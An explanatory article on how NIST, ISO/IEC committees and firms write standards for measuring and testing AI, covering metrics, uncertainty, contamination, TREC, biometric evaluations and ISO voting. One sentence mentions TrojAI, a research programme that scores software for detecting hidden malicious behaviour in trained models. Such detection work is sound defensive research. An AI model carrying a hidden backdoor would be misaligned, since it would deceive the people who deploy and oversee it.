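# Technical standards for measuring and testing AI: how scientific agencies and developers write them together

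## Measurement terms, kinds of standard and the bodies that write them

Technical standards for measuring and testing artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that specify what to measure in a machine-learning system, how to run the test and how to report the result. Government scientific agencies, above all the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop many of the methods and run some of the tests themselves. Expert committees turn a few of those methods into formal standards. Throughout the process, researchers at technology firms supply models, data and committee members, and tell the agencies what a test would cost their firms and what they cannot disclose. NIST has done this kind of work since the late 1960s, when it began evaluating automatic fingerprint matchers. Chatbots and other general-purpose systems pose a harder problem because people disagree about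 what a test of them measures.

### A chatbot and 200 exam questions

Suppose a firm gives its chatbot 200 multiple-choice questions like those in law school exams. The chatbot gets 150 right, so the firm reports a score of 75%.

The property the firm wants to determine is called the measurand, a term from metrology, the science of measurement. Here it might be the chatbot's accuracy on law questions of this type, and the 75% is only an estimate of it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop that June, defines related terms in a glossary. A metric is, loosely, a mathematical function that takes a system's outputs and returns a number or a category. A measurement method is a formally described process for taking a measurement, and a measurement is the application of a metric to a system using such a method.

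For the law exam the simplest metric is

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀₀) / 200,

where each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Other metrics fit the same answer sheet, and the choice can decide who wins. Take a second chatbot that gets 140 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 50. On plain accuracy it loses, 70% to 75%. If the examiner deducts half a point for every wrong answer, it wins by 135 points to 125.

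The measurement method covers the tester's remaining choices: how the instructions are worded, whether the chatbot may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and how a grader identifies the chosen option in a rambling answer. Two laboratories can use the same questions and metric but report different scores because only one allowed web search.

Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the true value of the measurand plausibly lies. The chatbot would probably have scored something other than 75% on a different 200 questions of the same kind. A rough calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool and takes the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n the number of questions. That gives √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about twice that far on either side of the score, so the firm should report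 something like 69% to 81%. Halving the range would take four times as many questions. Statisticians have proposed more refined models for benchmark scores, but even this rough range is often missing. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the research blog of NIST's AI testing centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that some presentations of results leave out error bars.

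Reliability is how consistent a result stays when the tester repeats the test and changes only things that should not matter. If the chatbot's score drops from 75% to 66% because someone rephrased the instructions, the test is not very reliable. Keller and colleagues list among their open questions how much benchmark results depend on the choice of prompt.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A highly reliable test can have very little validity. The chatbot may score 75% on the law exam every time, but that score is weak evidence of whether it can advise a client, because a client's question does not come with four possible answers. Keller and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics, in which people make claims about a system's mathematical reasoning when the test measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. They call the match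 between a testing procedure and the concept behind it construct validity. They treat generalisation, or whether a result carries over to other tasks and to real use, as a further problem. They think many current evaluations fail earlier, because the evaluators never state precisely what they measured.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The 200 questions and their answer key become a benchmark once a second firm runs them. Once the questions are public, they may also end up in training data, which is called contamination. If the chatbot's training text included 40 of the 200 questions with their answers, and it got all 40 right from memory, then it got 110 of the other 160 right, or 69%. Contamination has raised its overall score by six points, to 75%. The uncertainty calculation doesn't account for this, because it covers only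 random variation in which questions were selected. The usual defence is held-out (or sequestered) data, meaning test items that the tester keeps from developers.

A grocer weighing flour has none of these problems. A chain of calibrations connects the grocer's scale to a definition of the kilogram that everyone accepts. Until 2019 that definition was the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris, and since then it has rested on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a physical constant. The bag of flour will also weigh the same next week. For the chatbot, there is no unit of legal knowledge and no reference chatbot against which to check the exam, so 75% on one set of questions has no fixed relation to 75% on another. The chatbot may also change. The firm may release a new version in the spring or alter the current version's hidden instructions overnight, and the old score would then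 describe a system no longer in use.

Because of this, NIST did not believe in 2021 that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric or method for all of AI. It did not expect to reach every application individually either, so it planned to concentrate on those that most needed measurement. As a partial substitute for a reference object, it often builds baseline systems, some deliberately naive and some close to the state of the art, and runs them through the same test to put the other scores in context. Human baselines can also provide context. If practising lawyers average 72% on the 200 questions, the chatbot's 75% is easier to interpret, though Keller and colleagues note that many evaluations have no such comparison.

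### Four kinds of document

People use "standard" loosely for at least four kinds of document, and the differences matter to a firm deciding whether it has to comply.

An agency guideline is advice from a public body. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a recent example, the draft SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI, and uplift means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it.) NIST is not a regulator, and a firm that ignores its guidelines breaks no law, although a contract or a purchasing rule may require it to follow them. The title's caution fits the agency's older vocabulary. In the 2021 glossary, a guide is an approach that NIST itself proposes, whereas a best practice is one that a community already generally accepts.

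A voluntary consensus standard is a text agreed on by an open committee of interested parties. It too binds no one unless a law or a contract adopts it. It has influence because interested parties agreed on it and because customers ask suppliers whether they follow it.

Harmonised standards are specific to the EU and carry more legal weight. The European Commission requests them to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't must show for itself that it meets those requirements.

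The fourth and narrowest kind of standard is the test protocol, the written instructions that specify the data, permitted settings and scoring for one particular test. It binds only those who enter the test or sign an agreement to undergo it, but it can be strict. In TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden malicious behaviour in trained models, research teams submit detection software and NIST staff score it on data withheld from the teams. A team's software must run under NIST's conditions to earn a place on the leaderboard.

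A method can pass from one kind of document to another, usually in the direction NIST described in 2021. Once the metrics and methods for a property of AI systems have matured, the agency considers them as candidates for standardisation. This description does not specify who decides that a method is mature, and a firm that would have to apply the method has an interest in that decision.

### The bodies and their names

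NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, said in 2021 that it had designed and run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems, in fields from speech recognition to robotics. The main international committee is SC 42, formed in 2017. It is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC formed in 2021. JTC 21 drafts the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

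Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Japan, Singapore and Canada also have institutes. The American one is part of NIST and has had three names. Under President Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described as a testing ground of sorts for new models that worked with companies on evaluation and standards. The new name in that headline was never used. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. It was still called CAISI on 21 July 2026, when Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that its head had resigned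 after three months and that NIST's director would stand in. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The last change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) across the executive branch, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. NIST renamed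 its long-standing topic page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), within a day. Other departments were slower, and in December Giella still found both terms side by side on their websites. An "SI system" in a NIST draft from November 2026 therefore means the same as an "AI system" in one from August.

The centre has a new name but mostly the same tasks. In 2025, according to SSTI, these included writing guidelines with the rest of NIST, helping industry to develop voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks. It also shows that the centre promotes American interests abroad, since one task is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The centre's leadership is less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White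 House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

### How an ISO/IEC standard comes about

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States, not companies or individuals. Each body decides which committees to join and whether to be a participating or observing member. Only participating members vote on drafts, though ISO explains that observing members can follow the work and comment.

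A company researcher who wants to shape a standard, such as one on reporting chatbot exam scores, starts by having her employer join the national committee that follows SC 42's work. In the United States, this is a committee of the standards organisation INCITS. She helps settle the national position there, and if the other members agree, the national body nominates her as an expert to the international working group that writes the text. According to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*, such committees include experts from the relevant industry, consumer associations, academia, non-governmental organisations and government. Under the rules, she sits in the working group as an independent expert and does not represent her country. Her employer still pays her salary and usually her travel, which is one reason large firms find it easier than consumer groups to keep people involved for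 years.

The text then moves through six numbered stages. The thresholds below come from ISO's summary of its voting rules. The binding rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, which the two organisations revise regularly.

| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (10) | Members of the committee vote for three months on whether to start | A simple majority of participating members, and at least five willing to nominate experts |
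| Preparatory (20) | A working group writes successive working drafts | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee (30) | Participating members comment and vote on a committee draft | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry (40) | All national bodies vote and comment on the draft International Standard for three months | Two thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
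| Approval (50) | All national bodies vote yes or no on the final draft for two months | The same two thresholds |
| Publication (60) | ISO's central office publishes the standard | |

SC 42 works under a variant of these rules. ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) adds a preliminary stage before the proposal, for ideas not ready for a vote. According to ISO's guide for delegates (2020), the committee stage is optional, and a text can go straight to publication after a unanimous vote at the enquiry stage.

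The double threshold lets a minority of national bodies send a draft back to the committee. Suppose SC 42 had 30 participating members and 40 national bodies voted on the reporting standard. If 22 of the 30 voted yes, the draft would have the support of more than two thirds of participating members. But if the other eight and three of the ten remaining voters voted no, the 11 negative votes would be more than a quarter of the 40 cast, and the draft would go back. A firm with subsidiaries in several countries can raise the same objection through several national bodies at once, though in each of them it has to persuade people from other organisations.

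For a researcher whose product changes every few months, the time a standard takes to develop may matter more than the votes on it. ISO has allowed three years for a project on its default schedule and two on its accelerated one. A standard that named particular benchmarks or model features could be out of date by the time it was published. Committees therefore have good reason to standardise vocabulary, reporting and process, and to leave the test questions to protocols and guidelines that an agency can revise faster.

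### What firms ask for, and how

A practical constraint is a limit that can keep a firm from running a test as written. The most familiar is cost. Multiple-choice questions are cheap to grade, but if the 200 questions called for essays, the firm would have to pay lawyers to mark them again for every new version of the chatbot. NIST has worked on this problem with a method it calls active evaluation. The tester starts with a large pool of unlabelled items, runs the systems on all of them, and then chooses step by step which items are worth paying an expert to label, to keep both the labelling effort and the uncertainty low.

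Time is a separate limit, because a six-week test is of little use to a firm that releases its model in four. Access is a problem for both sides. An outside tester may want a version of the model without its safety filters, or a view of its internal workings. Keller and colleagues ask when a model's reasoning and hidden activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) would support more reliable measurements than its outputs alone. For a closed model, only the developer can supply either. The developer may want to see test items that the tester has good reason to withhold. Confidentiality is also a problem, because firms guard their training data and unreleased models as trade secrets, yet nobody can check properly for contamination without knowing what was in the training data.

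The law can rule out a test, for example when the test items contain personal data or classified material. The product's design can also rule one out. A protocol may require the model to stay fixed during the test, or to give the same answer when a question is repeated, and many commercial services meet neither requirement.

Firms put these points to the agencies and committees through five main channels:

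- Committee seats, by the national route above. These give the most direct hold on the wording of a formal standard.
- Written comments on drafts. Anyone can send them, and NIST gave 90 days, until 22 February 2027, for comments on its uplift draft.
- Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), the contracts under which a US federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The US centre has used agreements of this type to test developers' models.
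- Consortium membership. NIST set up a consortium around its AI Safety Institute in 2024, with more than 200 organisations at the start, among them most of the large US developers.
- Submitted systems. A firm that enters its software in a NIST evaluation also shows the agency, without writing a word, whether the test runs on a real product and whether it can tell good systems from poor ones.

The five channels differ considerably in how much of a public record they leave. NIST often publishes the comments it receives, so readers can compare a firm's request with the next draft. ISO working groups share their drafts and discussions only with members, and research agreements usually keep whatever the firm discloses confidential. Outsiders can therefore best trace a firm's influence through the most public channel it used, though the firm may have had more influence through another.

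## Shared test data and blind evaluations, 1960s to 2010s

By 1969 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had more fingerprint cards than its staff could compare by hand. It hired the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was called until 1988, to study whether computers could do the comparing. Examiners identify a print by its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. NBS had to find ways to scan the cards, record these points and search a large file for a matching pattern, and it needed to know how often the search would go wrong. A NIST history of biometric testing lists a 1970 report by J. Wegstein of NBS that covered two kinds of test. In a closed-set test every print searched has a match in the file, while in an open-set test some do not. Open-set tests are harder, and closer to police work, because the right answer may be that nobody in the file matches.

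That work served one customer. In 1987 NIST began a different kind of test, in which many outside laboratories tried their systems on the same data. It started with speech recognition and added text retrieval in 1992, both with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. NIST added speaker recognition in 1996 and face recognition around 2000.

In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a pioneer of search by word statistics, tried to persuade the database company DIALOG to adopt his methods. DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tried them on a large collection, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). The largest public collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. A few researchers had bigger ones from companies, but outsiders could not check their results. In 1991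 Donna Harman of NIST built a collection of about 750,000 documents for a DARPA programme, then persuaded DARPA to let everyone use it and to pay for a workshop. About 25 organisations attended the workshop, the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992.

TREC runs on a yearly cycle, and the speech tests worked in much the same way. Researchers propose tasks, called tracks, in November, and a committee picks the year's set in December. Participants receive the documents around March and can build and tune their systems on them and on questions from earlier years. The new questions arrive in late spring, and participants have six to eight weeks to return their results. That is too little time to change much, so they have to prepare their systems in advance. In late summer, assessors judge the results and NIST scores every system in the same way. The participants meet at NIST in November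 to discuss the scores, and the papers become public about six months later.

NIST required nearly every site in its 2010 speaker evaluation to send someone to the workshop. Rowe and colleagues stress that people at TREC discussed where their systems had failed, and call this uncommon even among academics.

### Word errors and detection costs

Speech recognition has the simplest score. A program lines up the system's transcript with one that a person has checked, and counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). The word error rate is

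(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript.

A system that makes 5 substitutions, 3 deletions and 2 insertions in a 100-word passage has a word error rate of 10%. A very bad system's rate can exceed 100%, because there is no limit on how many extra words it can insert.

*Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, by NIST staff, reports that the lowest word error rate in a 1995 pilot test on *Marketplace*, a radio business programme, was 27%. By 1998 the lowest rate on broadcast news was 13.5%, for a system from IBM, but NIST ran significance tests and found no reliable difference between the systems from IBM, the French laboratory LIMSI and a group at Cambridge University.

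Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so losing "not" counts the same as losing "the". How much that matters depends on how the transcript is used. In 1998 NIST also tested how well search engines could find stories in about 100 hours of recorded news. On a retrieval measure that runs from 0 to 1, a University of Massachusetts team scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with transcripts from a speech recogniser. Error rates that counted only names of people, places and organisations tracked the retrieval scores best. The ordinary word error rate therefore exaggerates the harm a poor transcript does to someone searching for a story.

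Speaker recognition needs a different score because each trial ends in a yes or a no: is this the voice of the named speaker or not? A system can miss the right speaker or raise a false alarm on someone else. NIST combines the two in a detection cost:

C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target).

P_miss and P_fa are the system's error rates in the test. The organisers choose the other three numbers. C_miss and C_fa are weights for how serious each kind of error is, and P_target is the assumed share of trials in which the voice is the target's. P_target need not match the share in the test data.

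Suppose an analyst is searching telephone calls for one speaker. *The FFSVC 2020 Evaluation Plan* (2020), for a later speaker recognition contest that borrowed the formula from NIST, sets both costs at 1 and P_target at 0.01. System A misses 10% of the speaker's calls and raises false alarms on 2% of everyone else's. Its cost is

1 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0208.

System B misses 30% of the speaker's calls but raises false alarms on only 0.1% of the others, for a cost of 0.0040. A program that rejected every call without listening would have a cost of 0.01, which is still lower than system A's. If the error rates stay the same but a miss is weighted ten times as heavily, A's cost rises to 0.0298 and B's to 0.0310, putting A narrowly ahead.

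In practice NIST has used both values. Its workshop slides for 2010 give a miss cost of 1 in the core test and 10 in other conditions. Developers had to adapt, and some of them published *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which its subtitle describes as code for "Surviving the New DCF" (detection cost function). Part of the difficulty was that participants had to submit an accept or reject decision for each trial as well as a score. NIST calculated the main cost from the decisions, and a second, minimum cost from the scores, using the threshold that would have worked best. A large gap between the two means the system separates voices well but its developer set the threshold badly. By 2021 NIST was averaging the cost over two values of P_target, 0.01 and 0.05, as *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) records, so the ranking depended less on a single assumption. Formal standards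 for classifier metrics came only after decades of this practice.

### Pooling documents for human judgement

In text retrieval, the answer key takes the most work. The TREC-8 collection of 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so a complete key would have taken some 26 million human judgements. TREC instead used pooling, a shortcut that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. For each topic, NIST took the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs (a run is one system's set of ranked lists), removed the duplicates and gave the rest to an assessor. Assessors made 86,830 judgements in all, about 0.3% of the possible total. TREC counted every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

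TREC's main score, mean average precision, is higher when a system ranks relevant documents near the top. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the precision at those points is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A relevant document that the system never finds contributes zero. The final score is the mean of these averages over all topics.

A new search engine may find relevant documents that no earlier system found. Because these documents lie outside the pool, the engine would get no credit for them. In 1998 a researcher named Zobel devised a test, now known as the leave-out-uniques test, to estimate how much this lowers a score. The test takes a system that did contribute to the pool, deletes from the answer key every relevant document that only this system found, and scores the system again. The drop shows how much lower the system would have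 scored had it not contributed.

The drop was small for most of the English collections. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) lists average drops of 2.2% for TREC-3, 0.5% for TREC-5 and 0.8% for TREC-8, about as much as a change of assessors would cause. Two cross-language collections had larger drops, of 6.3% and 8.0%.

Then in 2005 one run failed the test badly. Its developer, Chris Buckley, had built its queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant in an older collection, so it searched for many words besides those in the topic's title. Without its own contributions to the pool, its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202. Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the new collection, which had about a million documents, roughly twice as many as the old one. NIST had pooled only the top 55 documents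 from each run. In a large collection many documents contain the title words, and ordinary systems rank those first, so they fill the pool and crowd out other kinds of relevant document. NIST could not keep deepening the pools as collections grew, because it had to pay for every judgement. Buckley and Voorhees had already found, in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, that the usual scores were unreliable when much of the answer key was missing, and had proposed a measure that copes better with the gaps.

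In TREC's 2019 deep learning track, most neural systems beat traditional ones when they had enough training data, according to *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020). Neural systems added to the worry about old collections, because they work so differently that they might well find relevant documents the engines of 1999 had missed. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin checked this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). They ran three neural systems and two traditional ones on the TREC-8 collection, and pooled the top 50 results with those of 52 old runs that had never contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 documents that were new to the pool and found only 158 relevant. The researchers ranked all 134 runs with the old answer key and with the enlarged one. The two rankings had a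 correlation above 0.99, where 1 means identical order.

This is good evidence for TREC-8, which had deep pools and contributions from people who searched by hand. It is weaker evidence about neural systems in general. The three in the study were trained on a different collection and not adapted to this one, and they ranked 52nd, 85th and 96th under the old key. A stronger system might have found more documents that the 1999 assessors never saw.

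### What TREC was worth

TREC cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST hired the research institute RTI International to find out whether it had been worth the money, and Rowe and colleagues wrote the resulting report. They compared what happened with a hypothetical world without TREC, in which researchers would have had to build their own collections or use poorer ones. They surveyed researchers to estimate the dollar value of the difference. Of the 404 who responded, 93 were in the United States. Of those 93, 28 worked at software or search companies and 61 at universities.

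The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to the respondent's organisation, then raised or lowered the sum until the answer changed. The first sum included half the labour cost of the organisation's search researchers for the years they had used TREC, at a standard rate of about $146,000 a year each. It also included membership for those years in an organisation that distributes language data, which cost companies $200,000 a year. For a company with ten such researchers and ten years of use, the opening question would be whether TREC had been worth at least $9.3 million.

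The benefits came to $105 million based on the survey answers alone. Rowe and colleagues then assumed that organisations outside the survey had gained as much per dollar of research spending as those in it, which raised the total to $153 million. After discounting at 7% a year, the return per dollar of cost was $3.35 using the lower figure and $5.07 using the higher.

These ratios are less certain than they look. The researchers warn that the first sum mentioned can influence the answers, and a sum in the millions is a strong hint. Nearly all respondents had used TREC's test collections. Even so, TREC would have lost money only if the benefits were overstated more than threefold, and the estimate leaves out benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents thought web search had become 215% faster at meeting a need between 1999 and 2009, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement.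 That would have saved American users up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues left this figure out of the total, partly because people with worse search engines would probably have searched less.

Companies reported practical gains from TREC. One researcher at a web search firm told interviewers that people who had worked with TREC's materials made better hires. A NIST presentation quotes IBM as writing that what it learned at TREC had helped improve its products.

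### Returning answers or handing over software

In TREC and the speech tests, NIST prepared the test sets, and companies ran their own systems on them and returned only the output. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* describes this division of work for speech. The companies kept their code and models in-house, although their researchers were expected to describe their methods at the workshop.

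The arrangement also looks cheap. Rowe and colleagues put the cost of taking part in TREC's 2009 web track at $1,757, including a $395 fee and travel. They left out salaries, reasoning that the researchers would have been doing research anyway. That is fair for a university group, but a company that takes engineers off a product for two months would count their salaries as a cost.

A blind evaluation can also allow corrections after the results are released. On 5 April 2000 NIST (2000) released results for a test on telephone conversations. Within a day it had learned of a bug in the research firm BBN's system, and by 11 April it had added corrected runs from BBN and AT&T. It kept the faulty BBN run in the record with "bug" added to its name.

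The weakness is that the test items leave NIST, so a participant could look at them or tune a system to them, and NIST would have to trust that nobody had. Once the answers are released too, the test cannot be used blind again. NIST therefore withheld the answer key for part of its 2010 speaker evaluation. That part used Greybeard, a collection that would be very hard to replace because it contains recordings of 166 people whose earlier calls went back as far as 1990.

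In its fingerprint and face tests, NIST asks companies for their software and runs it on data the companies never see. This lets NIST use real visa photographs or police records, which it could not easily share with many companies. It can also use the same images for years to compare new software with old. One fingerprint test covered 34 commercial systems from 18 companies, and NIST reported that the best were right more than 99% of the time. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had required that study because the government wanted to use fingerprints at the border.

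This is a bigger commitment for the company. NIST's *Fingerprint Vendor Technology Evaluation*, a report on the 2012 test, describes some of the work. Engineers had to fit their software to NIST's interface, with separate steps for extracting features from a print, preparing the file and searching it. The software then had to pass a validation check and run within NIST's limits. The company also has to give NIST a working copy of something it sells and trust NIST to guard it. In the face tests, it also gives NIST permission to publish the results, good or bad.

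Companies can limit the exposure by sending a prototype. The software in the face tests was not necessarily on sale, so a published score may not describe the product a buyer is offered. Voluntary tests also depend on companies taking part. When NIST revived its fingerprint search test in 2025 after a 13-year gap, the first entries came from only two companies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. In 2026, NIST returned to the idea of secret data with a programme for language models.

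### The 2019 study of face recognition and demographics

The best-known result of the software arrangement is a study of whether face recognition works equally well for everyone. Critics had pointed to two studies in which software misclassified the sex of Black women far more often than that of other people. Those studies tested whether software could tell a person's sex from a photograph, while *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how well it could tell whether two photographs show the same person.

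They tested 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came in four sets from US government files: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and border crossing photographs. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other sets the researchers used country of birth instead, and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

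A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and a pair that reaches it counts as a match. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative fails to match two photographs of one person. Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody, so Grother and colleagues held the threshold fixed. Many academic studies had instead fixed the false positive rate for each group and compared only false negatives, which can hide differences in false positives. Suppose a border gate's threshold produces one false positive in 10,000 comparisons for one group and one in 100 for another. A study that adjusted the threshold for each group until both had one in 10,000 would report no difference in false positives, but travellers at the gate would still face a hundredfold difference.

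The study found differences of about that size. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, false positives were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, but a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

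A false positive at a locked door lets in the wrong person, which is a problem for the owner, while a false negative usually means only a second try. In a search for visa fraud, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

Some of the one-to-many algorithms, which search a whole database for a face, had no detectable demographic differences in false positives. They included algorithms from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, emphasises that the most accurate technologies had undetectable differences, and says this calls claims of inherent bias into question. That is a fair point about what is technically possible, but Grother and colleagues found differences in most of the algorithms they tested.

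Critics also questioned the validity of NIST's tests, arguing that they used good photographs and so did not carry over to everyday conditions. Grother and colleagues answered part of this objection. They found that false positives differed between groups even in high-quality images, so poor photography could not be the whole explanation, and the border pictures were of lower quality anyway. But they used no images from the internet or surveillance cameras, so the study does not show what happens with those. They also did not try to explain the differences between groups. The Chinese results suggest that training data play a part, but NIST ran the algorithms as it received them and did not retrain any to test this.

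### Whether a shared metric narrows research

People who depend on a shared test have reason to work on whatever it measures. A new method often starts out worse than a well-tuned old one, so a laboratory that has to show a lower error rate every year may not pursue it. Anything the scoring formula leaves out, such as speed, is also easy to neglect. In the 1998 broadcast news test, the system with the lowest word error rate among those with no limit on computing was far too slow for newsroom use. It took about 2,000 times as long as the recordings lasted, or some 6,000 hours for three hours of audio.

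NIST addressed that case with a separate contest for systems that could process a recording in less than ten times its length. The best entry had a word error rate of 16.1%, so a 200-fold cut in running time added less than three percentage points to the error rate.

The organisers' more general reply is that they keep changing the task. The speech tests moved from people reading newspaper articles aloud to real broadcasts, with music, background noise and unscripted talk. The speaker tests also used harder data as systems improved. *Two decades into speaker recognition evaluation* lists this policy among the hallmarks of the series. By 2000 TREC had ended its two original tracks, and over the years it added others on video, spam, genomics and legal documents. Another complaint is that test collections are unlike real searching. NIST replies in a presentation on TREC's methods that the scores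 are for comparing systems with one another, not for predicting how well any of them will serve a user, though it concedes that realism is a concern.

The reply is weakest where companies had moved ahead of the public data. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on retrieval, but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up in size. TREC had tried to keep up by running a series of tracks on ever larger sets of web pages. But by the end of that decade the big search engines claimed to index 20 billion pages, and the companies owned the records of what people searched for and clicked on. Several survey respondents wanted TREC to ask companies for data that participants could use, but the companies' competitors would have wanted to see that data too.

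Nobody can say how much these tests narrowed research, because there is no way to know which methods researchers would have pursued without them. It is easier to establish that developers follow the score, because NIST's own staff say so. Since 2017 NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one face algorithms figures on demographic differences, hoping the developers would reduce those differences. Grother and colleagues admit that a developer's main incentive in the test was to lower the overall false negative rate, while the large differences were in the false positives. NIST planned to change its reporting to push developers towards equal false positive rates for all groups. NIST could not determine by measurement how close to equal the rates should be, and in 2019 no biometric application had a formal limit on the difference.

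## The first formal standards for testing machine learning, 2017 to 2023

NIST could build each of its older evaluations around one task, such as finding documents or matching faces. By the late 2010s, companies were selling machine learning to hospitals, banks and car makers, and no agency ran a shared test for most of these uses. As a result, according to NIST's 2021 measurement plan, organisations often deployed AI systems without measuring important properties, and several had dropped or suspended a system they had paid for after signs of a problem appeared.

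ISO and IEC had already set up SC 42 to write general standards. At a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, its parent committee, JTC 1, voted unanimously to create it. The ballot paper, IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017), calls new standards "necessary for widespread acceptance and use of AI in global society". SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its American chair, Wael William Diab, was then a senior director at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to Robotics and Automation News (2018). Such links are hard to trace in the committee's own papers. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists the officers by country but not by employer. By then the committee had more than 800 experts and members from 75 countries, and it had published 40 documents and started 61 more.

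SC 42 writes for all industries, which limits what its members can agree on. A spam filter that misses one message in ten is tolerable, but a cancer test with the same miss rate may not be. The members could agree on definitions, procedures and what testers should report. They could also choose how firmly to commit themselves. ISO and IEC publish technical reports, which only give information, and technical specifications, which can contain requirements but cover subjects that are still changing. A full International Standard has to pass the votes described earlier.

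### Scoring a classifier

In 2022 SC 42 published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on testing classifiers, programs that sort items into classes such as spam and not spam. The tester defines the task, picks metrics that suit it, prepares the data and equipment, collects the classifier's answers and calculates the results. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022* (2023).

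A few of the rules are mandatory. Testers must run all the models they are comparing on the same test data. None of that data may appear in the training data, and developers may not use it to adjust a model's settings. Nobody may change the hardware or system software during the test.

Other provisions deal with subtler mistakes. For example, software meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers can score well by recognising voices if recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data. That would not help it with a stranger. Similarly, a classifier trained only on sharp pictures of cats and blurry pictures of dogs may learn to sort pictures by resolution.

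SC 42 also warns against relying on plain accuracy. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a disease. A program that flags nobody is right about the 990 healthy people, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses all 10 patients. Testers should therefore not compare models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. The committee also advises them to consider a trivial baseline that always picks the more common class, as this program does.

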